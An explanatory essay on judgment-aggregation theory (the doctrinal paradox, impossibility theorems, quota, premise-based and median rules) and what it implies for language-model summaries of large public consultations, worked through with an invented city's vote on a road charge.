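# Can a language model aggregate millions of citizens' views without incoherence or hidden agenda-setting?

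## What does it mean to combine citizens' judgments, and what are language models asked to do?

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' views on several connected questions into a collective view. It belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, and draws on law, philosophy, economics and computer science. Its central puzzle is about votes and arose in courtrooms in the 1980s. It has recently become relevant to written comments too, because governments use large language models to condense thousands or even millions of public comments into a short account of what people think.

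### A million citizens and a road charge

Suppose a city puts three propositions to its million citizens. A proposition here is a claim that a person or group can accept or reject.

- p: traffic pollution does serious harm here.
- q: a road charge would cut traffic.
- r: the city should introduce the charge.

Everyone agrees that the city should introduce the charge if and only if pollution does serious harm and a charge would cut traffic; in symbols, r if and only if (p and q). Real residents would also ask about cost and fairness, which the example leaves out to keep the arithmetic simple. The citizens divide as follows.

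| Citizens | p (serious harm) | q (charge would work) | r (introduce it) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400,000 | accept | accept | accept |
| 200,000 | accept | reject | reject |
| 200,000 | reject | accept | reject |
| 200,000 | reject | reject | reject |
| **Share accepting** | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| **Majority view** | accept | accept | reject |

Every citizen is consistent, since those who accept both p and q want the charge and those who doubt either one do not. Yet the majority views in the bottom row contradict each other. Majorities of 60 to 40 accept that pollution does serious harm and that a charge would cut traffic, but a majority of the same size rejects the charge, even though everybody agrees that it follows from those two claims.

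This happens because the majority for p and the majority for q are different groups of people. Each has 600,000 members, but only 400,000 citizens, a minority of the city, belong to both. So without any citizen changing their mind, an official who asks only about the charge will get "no", while one who asks about harm and effectiveness and infers the answer about the charge will get "yes".

### From courts to groups in general

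The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the problem in 1986, in work on courts with several judges. List (2012) retells their example in *Judgment aggregation*. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, and the law makes the defendant liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain action and the defendant did it. One judge accepts both points. Another thinks the contract forbade the action but the defendant never did it, and the third thinks the reverse. Two of the three judges accept each point, but two also reject liability. The verdict therefore depends on whether the court counts votes on the reasons (the premise-based procedure) or on the verdict (the conclusion-based procedure). Kornhauser named this problem the doctrinal paradox in 1992. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment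 Aggregation*, the French mathematician Poisson had pointed out a similar problem in 1837, as had the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921.

The philosopher Philip Pettit saw that the puzzle can arise outside courts, and in 2001 he gave it a broader name, the discursive dilemma, to cover any group that needs a common position on connected propositions. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, give a starker example from a workplace. Three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee accepts two of these conditions, and each rejects a different one. Every condition therefore passes by two votes to one, but all three employees reject the sacrifice. If the group reasoned from its majority views on the conditions,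 it would adopt a conclusion that none of its members holds.

The problem can also arise when no proposition is labelled a reason or a conclusion. List imagines a government considering three claims: that it can afford a budget deficit, that if it can afford a deficit it should spend more on education, and that it should spend more on education. A third of the members accept all three claims, a third accept only the first, and a third accept only the second. Two-thirds majorities then accept the first two claims and reject the third, which follows from them.

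The connected questions can come up at different times. List and Pettit describe a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. When it debates other spending in September, its earlier votes limit what it can say without contradicting itself. A government that runs one consultation after another faces much the same constraint.

List and Pettit conclude from these cases that two demands conflict. People want a group's view on each question to respond to what members think about that question, and they also want the group's views to be consistent with each other. Letting the majority settle every question risks contradiction, so a group that guarantees consistency must sometimes overrule a majority.

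### Judgments, preferences and degrees of belief

In this theory, a judgment is a yes or no to a proposition. List and Pettit distinguish it from a credence, which is a degree of confidence, and from a preference, which ranks alternatives. A resident who is 70% sure that a charge would cut traffic has a credence. Someone who ranks a road charge above a parking levy, and the levy above doing nothing, has a preference ordering. Someone who accepts q has made a judgment.

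The theory of combining preferences is older than the theory of combining judgments. The Marquis de Condorcet found in 1785 that majorities can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, which leaves no winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow extended the problem beyond majority rule in 1951, proving that with three or more alternatives, no method of combining rankings meets a short list of plausible conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Franz Dietrich and Christian List later connected the two theories by deriving a version of Arrow's theorem from a theorem about judgments. But the road charge fits judgments more naturally than rankings, because the city needs both a position on the facts and a choice consistent with it.

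### The terms of the theory

The *agenda* is the set of propositions and their negations on which the group has to form a view. The city's agenda has six members: p, q, r, not p, not q and not r. Everyone shares the background assumption that r is true if and only if p and q are both true, and nobody votes on it.

A *judgment set* contains all the propositions on the agenda that one person, or the group, accepts. A citizen in the second row of the table has the judgment set {p, not q, not r}. A judgment set is complete if it includes either the proposition or its negation for every question, and consistent if all its members can be true together. There are eight ways to answer three yes-or-no questions. The link between p, q and r rules out four, and the other four are the rows of citizens in the table.

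A *profile* is the list of everyone's judgment sets, so the city's profile has a million entries. An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns each admissible profile into a collective judgment set. Majority voting on each proposition is one such rule, and here it produces {p, q, not r}. Another rule accepts a proposition only with two-thirds support. No proposition or negation on this agenda has more than 60% support, so that rule produces an empty set. A dictatorship, which always copies one fixed citizen's judgment set, is also an aggregation rule.

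Theorists then ask which conditions a good rule should meet. Four matter most.

*Universal domain* means that the rule accepts every combination of consistent and complete individual judgment sets. The city can't count its citizens' views only when they fall into a convenient pattern, so the rule must work for the profile in the table as well as for a unanimous one. List and Pettit admit that real people are often less consistent than this condition assumes. They argue that this strengthens their result, because inconsistent judgments are unlikely to remove a problem that arises even when everyone is consistent.

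*Collective rationality* means that the collective judgment set is complete, so it answers every question, and consistent, so its answers can all be true together. In the city, majority voting produces {p, q, not r}, which is inconsistent. The two-thirds rule produces an empty set, which is incomplete.

*Anonymity* means that the result does not change when people exchange judgment sets among themselves. If a bus driver and a professor of transport swap opinions, the city's view stays the same. An anonymous rule can therefore depend on how many citizens hold each judgment set (400,000, 200,000, 200,000 and 200,000) but not on who they are.

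*Independence* means that the collective judgment on a proposition depends only on individual judgments on that proposition. Suppose the 400,000 citizens who accept everything still do, but the other 600,000 now reject everything. The same people accept r as before, so an independent rule must give the same answer on r. But a rule that works out r from the majority views on p and q would switch from favouring the charge to opposing it, because support for each of p and q falls from 60% to 40%. The answer on r changes even though nobody's opinion of r has, so this rule violates independence.

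List and Pettit originally used a stronger condition, *systematicity*, which requires independence and also requires that the same acceptance criterion apply to every proposition on the agenda. A city that accepted p and q by simple majority but required two-thirds support for r could satisfy independence but not systematicity.

Ties aside, majority voting satisfies all of these conditions except collective rationality. List and Pettit proved that no rule can satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and systematicity together on an agenda with even simple logical links between propositions.

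### What a summariser does

Residents who write to their city council send paragraphs rather than judgment sets, and some of the paragraphs are long, angry and about several things at once. A summariser, meaning a language model with its prompts and surrounding software, has to turn many such contributions into a short text. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* uses the term "sense-making" for tools that analyse, cluster and summarise what citizens submit. In its collection of 50 cases from 22 countries, the OECD found that sense-making was among the most widespread uses of AI in public participation.

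A resident might write that the ring road is making her daughter's asthma worse, but that drivers would go around any charging zone. The summariser usually extracts the comment's claims, in this case that p is true and q is false, groups them with similar claims from other people, and writes a statement meant to represent them all. Some systems also predict how participants would rate a draft before they see it. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built to help groups find common ground, uses such predictions to choose among candidate statements.

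Extraction is harder than it sounds. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* describes an exercise in which 1,469 state employees left 2,477 comments on how to make government more efficient. The team wrote a prompt to extract problems and solutions from each comment, and planned to count which solutions came up most often. They gave up on the count because the comments held too much context and nuance to yield matching items. Instead, researchers sorted a random sample by hand to draw up a list of categories, and the model applied those categories to the rest. The result was 10 themes and 65 subthemes. But people can't accept or reject a theme such as "road charges", only a proposition about it, so the sorted comments are not yet a profile that an aggregation rule could use.

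Other designs do ask the model for a verdict. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) includes a training prompt that makes the model *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026)

 describes responsible for a "single, coherent consensus view" of many people's opinions. The model labels each opinion as agreement, disagreement or unclear, counts the labels, and takes whichever label covers more than half of the opinions as the direction of its statement. Suppose the city ran this procedure once for each of its three questions. It would get agreement on p, agreement on q and disagreement on r. Each of the three statements could be perfectly coherent, and together they would repeat the contradiction in the table.

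Governments already work at roughly the scale of the imaginary city. South Korea's new government ran a website called Everyone's Plaza for two months from June 2025. According to VentureSquare's *Bespin Global Completes Construction of the National Assembly Planning Commission's "Everyone's Plaza"*, which relays an announcement by the firm that built the site, officials reviewed 1,809,711 opinions and 13,470 policy proposals and took up 237 as state tasks. Software summarised and classified the suggestions and identified similar ones.

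In Britain, a tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, at a cost of £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of human reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. That comparison favors Consult, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one in particular. A fairer comparison uses the F1 score, a common measure of agreement, which was 0.79 and 0.82 between Consult and the two groups and 0.74 between the groups themselves. These scores measure whether comments are assigned to the right themes, but they don't show whether the majority views behind the themes are consistent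 with each other. Demand for Consult exceeds capacity, and the UK government's *Consult* (2026) reports that a rollout across all departments is planned for 2027.

Supporters of such tools see them as an aid to human deliberation. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that models can summarise and cluster thousands of contributions without drawing conclusions for participants, although they warn that summaries often underrepresent minority views. For the road charge, their argument holds as long as the summariser reports only the three percentages. If it has to write one consistent position for the whole city, it must go against the majority on at least one of the three propositions, and the votes alone do not determine which.

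A summariser can influence the outcome before it writes the final statement. An agenda-setter is anyone or anything that chooses, words, merges or orders the propositions, and a model that extracts and groups claims does some of this work. If it treats the comments as answers to "should the city introduce the charge?", the result is no, but if it treats them as evidence about harm and effectiveness and derives the decision from that, the result is yes. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues more generally that automated synthesis is not neutral, because each act of compression determines what is shown and what is lost. Residents who see only the finished paragraph could not tell that another was possible. This raises the questions of whether a language model's account of millions of people's views can be coherent while staying responsive to what they think, and whether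 anyone can see the choices that produced it.

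## What do the impossibility theorems prove?

Majority voting leaves the city with a contradictory position on the road charge. List and Pettit proved that a very large family of rules has the same defect, so switching to another rule would not necessarily fix it. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people whose agenda contains two separate propositions, the conjunction of the two ("both are true"), and the negations. On such an agenda, no aggregation rule satisfies all four of universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and systematicity. In the city's agenda, r stands in for the conjunction.

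### The proof, using the city's own votes

In the city, p, q and not-r each have 600,000 supporters. If systematicity and anonymity both hold, only the number of a proposition's supporters can affect whether it is accepted, so the city must accept all three or none.

If the rule accepts p, q and not r, it contradicts itself, because p and q together imply r. If it accepts none of the three, completeness forces it to accept not p, not q and r, which is also a contradiction because r implies both p and q. Universal domain requires the rule to produce a result for this profile.

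The proof does not depend on majority rule. It would still apply if the city required two-thirds support, accepted whatever a minority accepts, or accepted a proposition whenever its number of supporters was odd.

It also works for groups of any size from two upwards. The argument needs a profile in which p, q and not r have equal support, and two small blocks of people provide one:

- In a block of three, one person accepts everything, one accepts only p and one accepts only q. Each of p, q and not r has two supporters.
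- In a block of two, one person accepts everything and the other rejects everything. Each of p, q and not r has one supporter.

These blocks of two and three can make up any group of two or more people, and the city consists of 200,000 of each. When the group has an odd number of members, List and Pettit's own proof uses one block of three and adds pairs. In a group of 1,000,001, p, q and not r then have 500,001 supporters each. When the number is even, they use a tie between r and not r. They point out that a reader might therefore suspect that the theorem is about ties, but the odd case has none.

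### A rule that is consistent, anonymous and independent

For the road charge, a rule can be consistent, anonymous and independent at once, so "no rule can be all three" is a false summary of the theorem. Suppose the city accepts each of p, q and r only if every citizen accepts it, and otherwise accepts its negation. Everyone accepts r exactly when everyone accepts both p and q, so the city's answers are always consistent. The rule is anonymous because it doesn't matter which citizen holds which view, and independent because the result on each proposition depends only on citizens' views of that proposition. It also gives an answer on every proposition.

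It is also useless, because in the city it produces {not p, not q, not r}, and it would reject p even if 999,999 citizens accepted p.

Systematicity excludes this rule because p and not r have 600,000 supporters each, yet the city rejects p and accepts not r. The rule's specific fault is that it treats each proposition differently from its negation, although it treats p, q and r alike. The city needs a million supporters to accept p but only one to accept not p. *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2005) calls a rule unbiased if it treats every proposition and its negation equally. Unbiasedness is much weaker than systematicity, since an unbiased rule may still use different criteria for p and for r.

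List and Pettit discuss another unanimity rule, which accepts a proposition or its negation only if everyone does and otherwise takes no position. It is even-handed but incomplete, and in the city it answers none of the three questions.

The argument that the city can't find a rule between unanimity and majority has three steps. Suppose the rule is independent and consistent, and the city always adopts what everyone accepts. Say that a set of citizens can carry a proposition if the city accepts the proposition whenever exactly those citizens do.

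1. The same sets of citizens can carry p, q and r. Imagine that everyone accepts q. Each citizen's answer on r then matches that citizen's answer on p, and the city, which must accept q, has to match its answers in the same way. So any set that can carry p can carry r, and the reverse. The same reasoning works for q and r.
2. If one set carries p and another carries q, their overlap carries r. The city has accepted p and q, so it must accept r, and the only citizens who accept r are those in both sets.
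3. Repeating the second step shrinks the sets down to a core, a fixed group of citizens who belong to every set that can carry anything. The city accepts a proposition if and only if all members of the core accept it.

Economists call such a rule an oligarchy, although its members hold vetoes rather than full control. Anonymity requires that everyone or no one has a veto, so the core must be the whole city, which brings back the unanimity rule. Unbiasedness requires that rejecting p also take the agreement of the whole core. Two members who disagree would then leave the city with no answer, so the core can have only one member, and a city of a million can't satisfy both anonymity and unbiasedness.

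Dietrich and List reach the same conclusion without assuming that the city adopts unanimous views. Nehama (2018), in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, lists all the consistent and independent rules for this agenda without that assumption. They are the oligarchies, rules that always reject r and one of p and q, and a rule that always accepts everything. The unanimity rule is therefore the only anonymous, independent and consistent rule under which citizens' opinions can change the answer on the road charge.

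A single yes-or-no question causes no such trouble. In a companion paper, List and Pettit note that Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule for choosing between two options that accepts every combination of votes, treats voters equally, treats the options equally and responds to changes of mind in the right direction. Dietrich and List show that this possibility quickly disappears as the agenda grows, and conclude that in virtually all realistic problems, a rule with commonly accepted properties must favour some propositions over their negations. One could defend a bias towards "no" on r as caution about new policies, but it is harder to defend on p, which is a claim about health.

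### Agendas that leave only a dictator

Systematicity is controversial, and List and Pettit themselves call it demanding. A city might well want to judge a claim about pollution by different criteria than a decision about policy. Later theorists therefore asked what happens if the rule must satisfy only independence and the unanimity principle, which requires the group to accept whatever all its members accept. The answer depends on how the propositions on the agenda are connected.

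The relevant connection is conditional entailment. A proposition p conditionally entails r if p forces r once some further answers, such as q, are given, and those answers don't settle the matter by themselves. The rule must then let any set of citizens that can carry p also carry r. If chains of these entailments run from every proposition to every other, including from each proposition to its own negation, the same sets can carry every proposition. Systematicity then follows from independence without being assumed.

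Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, proved that when an agenda has such chains and meets a mild extra condition, only dictatorships satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, independence and the unanimity principle. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, independently proved the same result. They also showed that if an agenda fails either condition, some non-dictatorial rule meets all four requirements in any group of three or more.

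This theorem applies to rankings. Suppose the citizens rank the road charge, a parking levy and doing nothing, and start from the judgment that the charge is better than the levy.

- If the levy is better than nothing, it follows that the charge is better than nothing.
- From "the charge is better than nothing", it follows that the levy is better than nothing, if the levy is better than the charge.
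- From "the levy is better than nothing", it follows that the levy is better than the charge, if nothing is better than the charge.

The chain has reached the opposite of its starting point. No citizen would reason like this, because the side conditions change at every step, but each step still limits the rule. Dietrich and List derived their version of Arrow's theorem, which covers rankings without ties, from this result.

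The road charge itself is an exception. Dokow and Holzman use its logical structure as an example and find ten conditional entailments. None leads from a rejection to an acceptance, so a chain that starts from not p can reach not r and not q, but never p. This is why oligarchies remain possible in this case.

| Conditions added to universal domain and collective rationality | Rules left for the road charge | Rules left for ranking three options |
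| --- | --- | --- |
| Systematicity and anonymity | None | None |
| Systematicity alone | Dictatorships | Dictatorships and inverse dictatorships |
| Independence and the unanimity principle | Oligarchies, including dictatorships | Dictatorships |
| Independence, the unanimity principle and anonymity | The unanimity rule | None |

An inverse dictatorship always adopts the opposite of one person's judgments. This rule is absurd, but it is consistent for strict rankings, because reversing a strict ranking yields another strict ranking. It fails for the road charge, because the opposite of {p, not q, not r} is {not p, q, r}, which is inconsistent.

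Adding a single question can remove this escape. Suppose the city adds a fourth proposition, s, that a detailed traffic study is worth paying for. Everyone agrees that s is true if and only if at least one of p and q is true. Rejecting s then requires rejecting both p and q, so the three-step argument applies to rejections as well. Accepting p requires the agreement of everyone in one fixed core, and rejecting p requires the agreement of everyone in another. The rule can produce an answer for every profile only if both cores consist of the same single person. The extra question therefore rules out every oligarchy except a dictatorship, so whoever chooses the questions also affects which rules remain possible.

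The mild extra condition excludes agendas whose propositions are linked only by whether the number of true ones is odd or even. One example contains p, q and the claim that p and q are either both true or both false. Such agendas allow a parity rule, which takes an odd-sized group of citizens and accepts a proposition if an odd number of them accept it. The rule gives consistent results, but any member of the group can reverse the result on any proposition by changing their view of it. Dokow and Holzman call this way around the impossibility narrow and unattractive.

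*Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (2025), by the computer scientist Yuval Filmus, extends Dokow and Holzman's classification to rules that drop the unanimity principle and so may overrule a unanimous group. The main results are also available in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

These theorems depend mostly on independence. Nehama reports an objection by Bruce Chapman and Philippe Mongin that a rule that looks at each proposition separately ignores people's reasons, which aggregation is meant to capture. If a resident opposes the charge only because she thinks it would not cut traffic, the city surely learns something from her answer on q. Nehama nevertheless offers several defences of independence. Law or fairness may require that a change of mind on one issue not affect the result on another. An independent rule is easy to explain to the public.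 A group may also vote on its questions at different meetings, as the city would if it consulted on pollution in spring and on the charge in autumn. Independence also helps protect a rule against strategic voting. Dietrich and List say the main value of their theorems is in showing which conditions a group has to relax.

### Estimates and other answers with many values

The questions so far have had yes-or-no answers, but public consultations also ask how much, how many and how likely. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) shows that taking averages or medians of the answers does not avoid the problem. In its example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and gross domestic product (GDP), and all agree that GDP is the product of the other two.

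| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| **Median** | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| **Average** | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Each expert's figures satisfy the equation, but the medians don't, because 106,000 times 26 million is 2,756 billion rather than 2,900 billion. The averages don't either, because 103,000 times 30 million is 3,090 billion. If a city asked residents to estimate the daily charge, the number of drivers who would pay it and the revenue, it could easily publish three figures in which the revenue doesn't equal the charge times the number of drivers.

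Dietrich and List prove that this is a general problem. Their theorem uses six conditions. Four carry over from yes-or-no questions: universality (another name for universal domain), collective rationality, anonymity and issuewise independence. The other two are new:

- **Pairwise neutrality:** if a group splits into two camps, each united behind one full set of answers, the same camp wins when the camps exchange their sets of answers.
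- **Reinforcement monotonicity:** if one more person adopts the group's full set of answers, the group's answers stay the same.

No rule satisfies all six when the problem is "non-simple". A problem is non-simple if some set of answers to three or more issues is inconsistent but becomes consistent when any one answer is removed. The medians in the table form such a set, because any two of the three figures are compatible but all three are not. In the city, p, q and not r form another, so this theorem covers the road charge too. The unanimity rule fails pairwise neutrality there, because a single citizen who rejects everything defeats 999,999 who accept everything, but would lose if the two sides exchanged views.

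Earlier theorems on many-valued questions required highly structured connections between the issues. This theorem requires only a single inconsistency of the right kind, and Dietrich and List note that it applies in many cases where one quantity is a function of two or more others. They regard issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity as more open to dispute than the other four conditions. Averaging violates reinforcement monotonicity. If half a group says 10 and half says 20, the average is 15, but if someone then switches from 10 to 15, the average rises above 15.

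Real residents would disagree about how r depends on p and q in the road charge example, but the theory still applies to them because the link can itself be treated as an issue. In their GDP example, Dietrich and List add a variable for which equation a person believes, and they count a person's answers as consistent if the answers fit that person's own equation.

### Does it help to tolerate rare contradictions?

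The theorems show that every rule of a certain kind fails for some profile, but not that it fails often. A city might accept a rule that contradicted itself once in a million consultations, especially if it was otherwise fair.

Nehama studies this possibility for agendas like the road charge. He measures a rule's inconsistency by the probability that it gives a contradictory result when each citizen's judgment set is drawn independently from the consistent ones, all equally likely. He proves that if an independent rule for n citizens contradicts itself with probability at most ε, then some perfectly consistent and independent rule gives a different result on less than a share 10(n²ε)^(1/5) of all profiles. So if ε is small enough, the rule is almost identical to an oligarchy, or to a rule that always rejects r and one of p and q. A similar result holds if the rule also violates independence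 slightly.

For a large population, "small enough" is very demanding. With a million citizens, the formula guarantees a difference below 10% only if the rule gives contradictory results in fewer than one profile in 10²². The bound therefore can't rule out an attractive rule that fails once in a million consultations.

Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019), in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation*, removed the dependence on group size. They proved that any rule whose inconsistency is below a certain threshold must be close to an oligarchy or a constant rule. The threshold depends on how close, but it is the same for three citizens as for a million. The theorem does not give a number for it. The result is especially restrictive for anonymous rules, which treat everyone alike and so cannot follow the vetoes of a particular handful of citizens. An anonymous rule that is nearly always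 consistent must therefore give nearly always the same answer on r, whatever people think.

Both results depend on how citizens form their opinions. Filmus and colleagues allow p and q to be popular or unpopular, but they assume that a citizen's views on the two are unrelated and that citizens don't influence each other. In the invented city, 60% accept p and 60% accept q. If the two views were unrelated, 36% would accept both, but 40% do, so even this example breaks the first assumption slightly. Real opinions on pollution and road charges are probably much more strongly related.

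Nehama calls his own assumption of equal probabilities "certainly unrealistic". He defends it as a natural starting point, and notes that no useful bound could hold for every pattern of opinion, because any rule always gives consistent results under some pattern. His bound does extend to other patterns, but it weakens in proportion to how much less likely they make any single profile than equal probabilities do. If each citizen independently drew a judgment set with the probabilities 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, as in the city's table, the rarest profiles would be 0.8^1,000,000 times as likely as under equal probabilities. That factor is about 10^(−96,910), which is too small for the bound to be of any use.

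## What are the ways out, and what does each cost?

No rule meets every condition, so a group that wants an answer has to choose one to give up. Anonymity is the least promising one to drop, because a city that lets one official's opinions settle everything is not really consulting its citizens. The serious proposals give up independence, completeness or universal domain, and they lead to different decisions on the road charge.

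### Voting on the reasons or on the decision

Under the premise-based procedure, the city votes only on p and q and derives r from the results, so it introduces the charge although 600,000 people oppose it. The procedure handles every profile, treats citizens equally and gives consistent and complete answers, but it violates independence.

The procedure can overrule far more people than that. If two citizens accepted both claims, 499,999 accepted only p, and 499,999 accepted only q, each claim would have 500,001 supporters. The city would then introduce a charge that 999,998 residents oppose. With three premises, the procedure can overrule everyone, as in List and Pettit's workplace example.

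Defenders of the premise-based procedure have two main arguments, which Dietrich and List set out in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007). One, from deliberative democracy, is that a group should base its decisions on reasons it has decided on together. The other is about accuracy. Suppose p and q are both true, and each citizen has a 60% chance of judging each claim correctly, independently of the other claim and of other citizens. About 600,000 of a million citizens will then accept each claim, so the premise-based procedure will almost certainly give the right answer. But only about 360,000 will accept both, so a direct vote on the charge will almost certainly give the wrong one. (If either claim is false, both methods will almost certainly be right.) This argument assumes that citizens judge independently, which Dietrich and List call unrealistic in *Collective intelligence through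 aggregation*, because people talk to each other and rely on the same evidence. One misleading news report about traffic could turn most of a city against q.

The result also depends on which propositions count as premises. For the road charge the choice seems natural, since residents support or oppose the charge because of what they think about p and q. The choice is less obvious for the three experts' estimates of output per worker, number of workers and GDP. If the panel multiplies its median output per worker by its median number of workers, it gets a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. If it starts from its median GDP and median number of workers instead, GDP is 2,900 billion euros, and output per worker rises from 106,000 to about 111,500 euros. Dietrich and List point out that there may be no clear way to decide which variables come first in a complex system such as an economy or the climate.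 Groups that decide propositions in sequence, with earlier answers binding later ones, have the same problem.

Under the conclusion-based procedure, the city votes only on r and rejects the charge by 600,000 to 400,000. A single answer can't be inconsistent, but the result is incomplete because the city takes no position on p or q. Dietrich and List associate this procedure with a liberal idea that a group should agree on what to do and leave the reasons private.

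That may suit a referendum, but it gives officials little help in deciding what to do next. Residents who doubt that a charge would work might support another traffic measure, while those who doubt that pollution does much harm probably won't support any. Officials can't explain the rejection by publishing the majority views on p and q alongside it, because that brings back the contradiction. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, considers the missing answers perhaps tolerable in law but unacceptable for judgment aggregation in general.

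### Raising the threshold

A city could instead keep voting on every proposition but require more than a simple majority. For the road charge, a threshold above two-thirds rules out contradictions, whatever views people hold.

The figure comes from the set {p, q, not r}. Theorists call this set minimally inconsistent because its members can't all be true, but any two can. Every consistent citizen rejects at least one of the three, so a million consistent citizens produce at least a million rejections. At least one proposition must then have 333,334 or more opponents, and so at most 666,666 supporters. If acceptance requires 666,667, the city can't accept all three.

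The same count works for any agenda. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) proves that if the agenda's largest minimal inconsistent set has k members, a single threshold for every proposition guarantees consistency exactly when it is above (k − 1)/k of the group. This holds for small groups too, although the threshold must be a whole number of people. When the questions are unrelated, the largest such sets are pairs like p and not p, so k is 2 and a simple majority is enough. If the city's residents also voted on whether r follows from p and q, that link would join the set, k would be 4 and the threshold would have to exceed three-quarters. A policy that depended on nine conditions would need more than 90%.

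In the city, a threshold above two-thirds settles nothing. That is less neutral than it sounds, because if the city has no view on r, drivers will presumably go on driving without paying a charge.

High thresholds can also lead the city to accept both reasons for the charge without accepting the conclusion. Suppose 400,000 citizens accept everything, 300,000 accept only p and 300,000 accept only q. Both p and q have 70% support and pass, but r has 40% and not r has 60%, so neither passes. Dietrich and List show that when an agenda's propositions are connected in this way, a single threshold for all of them avoids such gaps only if it is unanimity.

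The city could also set different thresholds for different propositions. To get an answer on every question, it would have to make rejection easier whenever it made acceptance harder. For the road charge, the only thresholds that meet Dietrich and List's conditions for consistent and complete answers give the unanimity rule again.

### Choosing the closest consistent position

Another family of rules compares whole positions. The best known is the median rule, which picks the consistent set of judgments with the fewest total disagreements across all citizens and questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these distance-based rules came into judgment aggregation from belief merging, a field of computer science that combines conflicting databases or expert opinions into one consistent set.

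The city has four consistent positions to choose from.

| City's position | Citizens who disagree on p | Citizens who disagree on q | Citizens who disagree on r | Total disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept p, q and r | 400,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 | 1.4 million |
| Accept only p | 400,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 | 1.4 million |
| Accept only q | 600,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 1.4 million |
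| Accept none | 600,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 | 1.6 million |

The rule eliminates only the last position. The other three tie but differ on the charge, so the outcome depends on the tie-break. If ties go to the position that most citizens hold, the city introduces the charge, because 400,000 people accept everything. If ties go to the status quo, the city doesn't introduce it.

The median rule produces a tie here because all three majorities are the same size. The majority position {p, q, not r} becomes consistent if the city reverses any one of its three answers, and the rule reverses the one with the smallest majority. If 610,000 people had accepted p and the same number had accepted q, with 600,000 still against the charge, the city would have adopted the charge under this rule despite the majority against it.

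Exact ties are unlikely among a million people, but two very different positions may well finish with close scores. In Slavkovik's example with 17 people and five questions, the rule adds up agreements instead of disagreements. The winning position scores 49 and the runner-up 48, although they give opposite answers to three of the five questions.

The median rule gives up independence, since the answer on r depends on how large the majorities on p and q are. It keeps universal domain, collective rationality (once there is a way to break ties) and anonymity, and it needs no distinction between premises and conclusions. But it counts every question equally, so the number of questions can change the result. If the city asked about the charge twice in different words, the charge would fail, because accepting everything would produce 2 million disagreements, while accepting only p or only q would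 produce 1.8 million.

A simpler rule of this kind adopts the complete judgment set that the most people hold, which in the city means accepting everything. Dietrich and List call it the global plurality rule and note that, of the six conditions in their theorem, it violates only independence. The rule becomes much less attractive as the agenda grows. Twenty unconnected yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, more than the city has citizens, so a tiny group with identical opinions could win.

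### When citizens' opinions line up

The contradiction in the city depends on a particular mix of opinions. Suppose nobody accepted only q, and of the million citizens, 400,000 accepted everything, 300,000 accepted only p and 300,000 accepted nothing. Majorities would then accept p, reject q and reject r, which is consistent. These three groups could not produce the contradiction in any proportions. It requires one majority to accept q and another to reject r. Any two majorities share at least one person, and nobody in these groups accepts q while rejecting r.

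*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) describes a general condition of this kind, called unidimensional alignment. A profile meets this condition if the people can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all to the left or all to the right of those who reject it. In the modified city, the line runs from those who accept everything, through those who accept only p, to those who accept nothing.

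The majority view then matches that of the person in the middle. Whatever that person accepts, everyone on one side accepts too, and together they form a majority. Since the person in the middle is consistent, so is the city. With an even number of people, two are in the middle, and the majority view is whatever they agree on. In the modified city, both accept only p.

The people in the original city can't form such a line. Those who accept everything are the only supporters of the charge, so they have to stand at one end. The people who accept only p must stand next to them to keep the supporters of p together, but the people who accept only q must also stand next to them to keep the supporters of q together, and there is room for only one of these groups.

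People can be aligned along a single dimension even if they disagree about the propositions themselves. In List's example, five people disagree about every proposition on the agenda, including the link between the premises and the conclusion, and majority voting still produces the complete and consistent view of the person in the middle. Dietrich and List mention a hypothesis that group discussion could create this alignment by leading people to see an issue in the same terms, even if they still disagree about it.

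Dietrich and List (2010), in *Majority voting on restricted domains*, describe conditions looser than alignment that still guarantee consistent majorities. Some allow a different line for each topic, so that a person can be on the left on social questions and on the right on economic ones. They also prove that on a very wide range of domains, if any consistent rule treats people equally and treats acceptance and rejection equally, that rule is majority voting. So when opinion lines up, a city has good reason to prefer majorities to the more complicated rules above.

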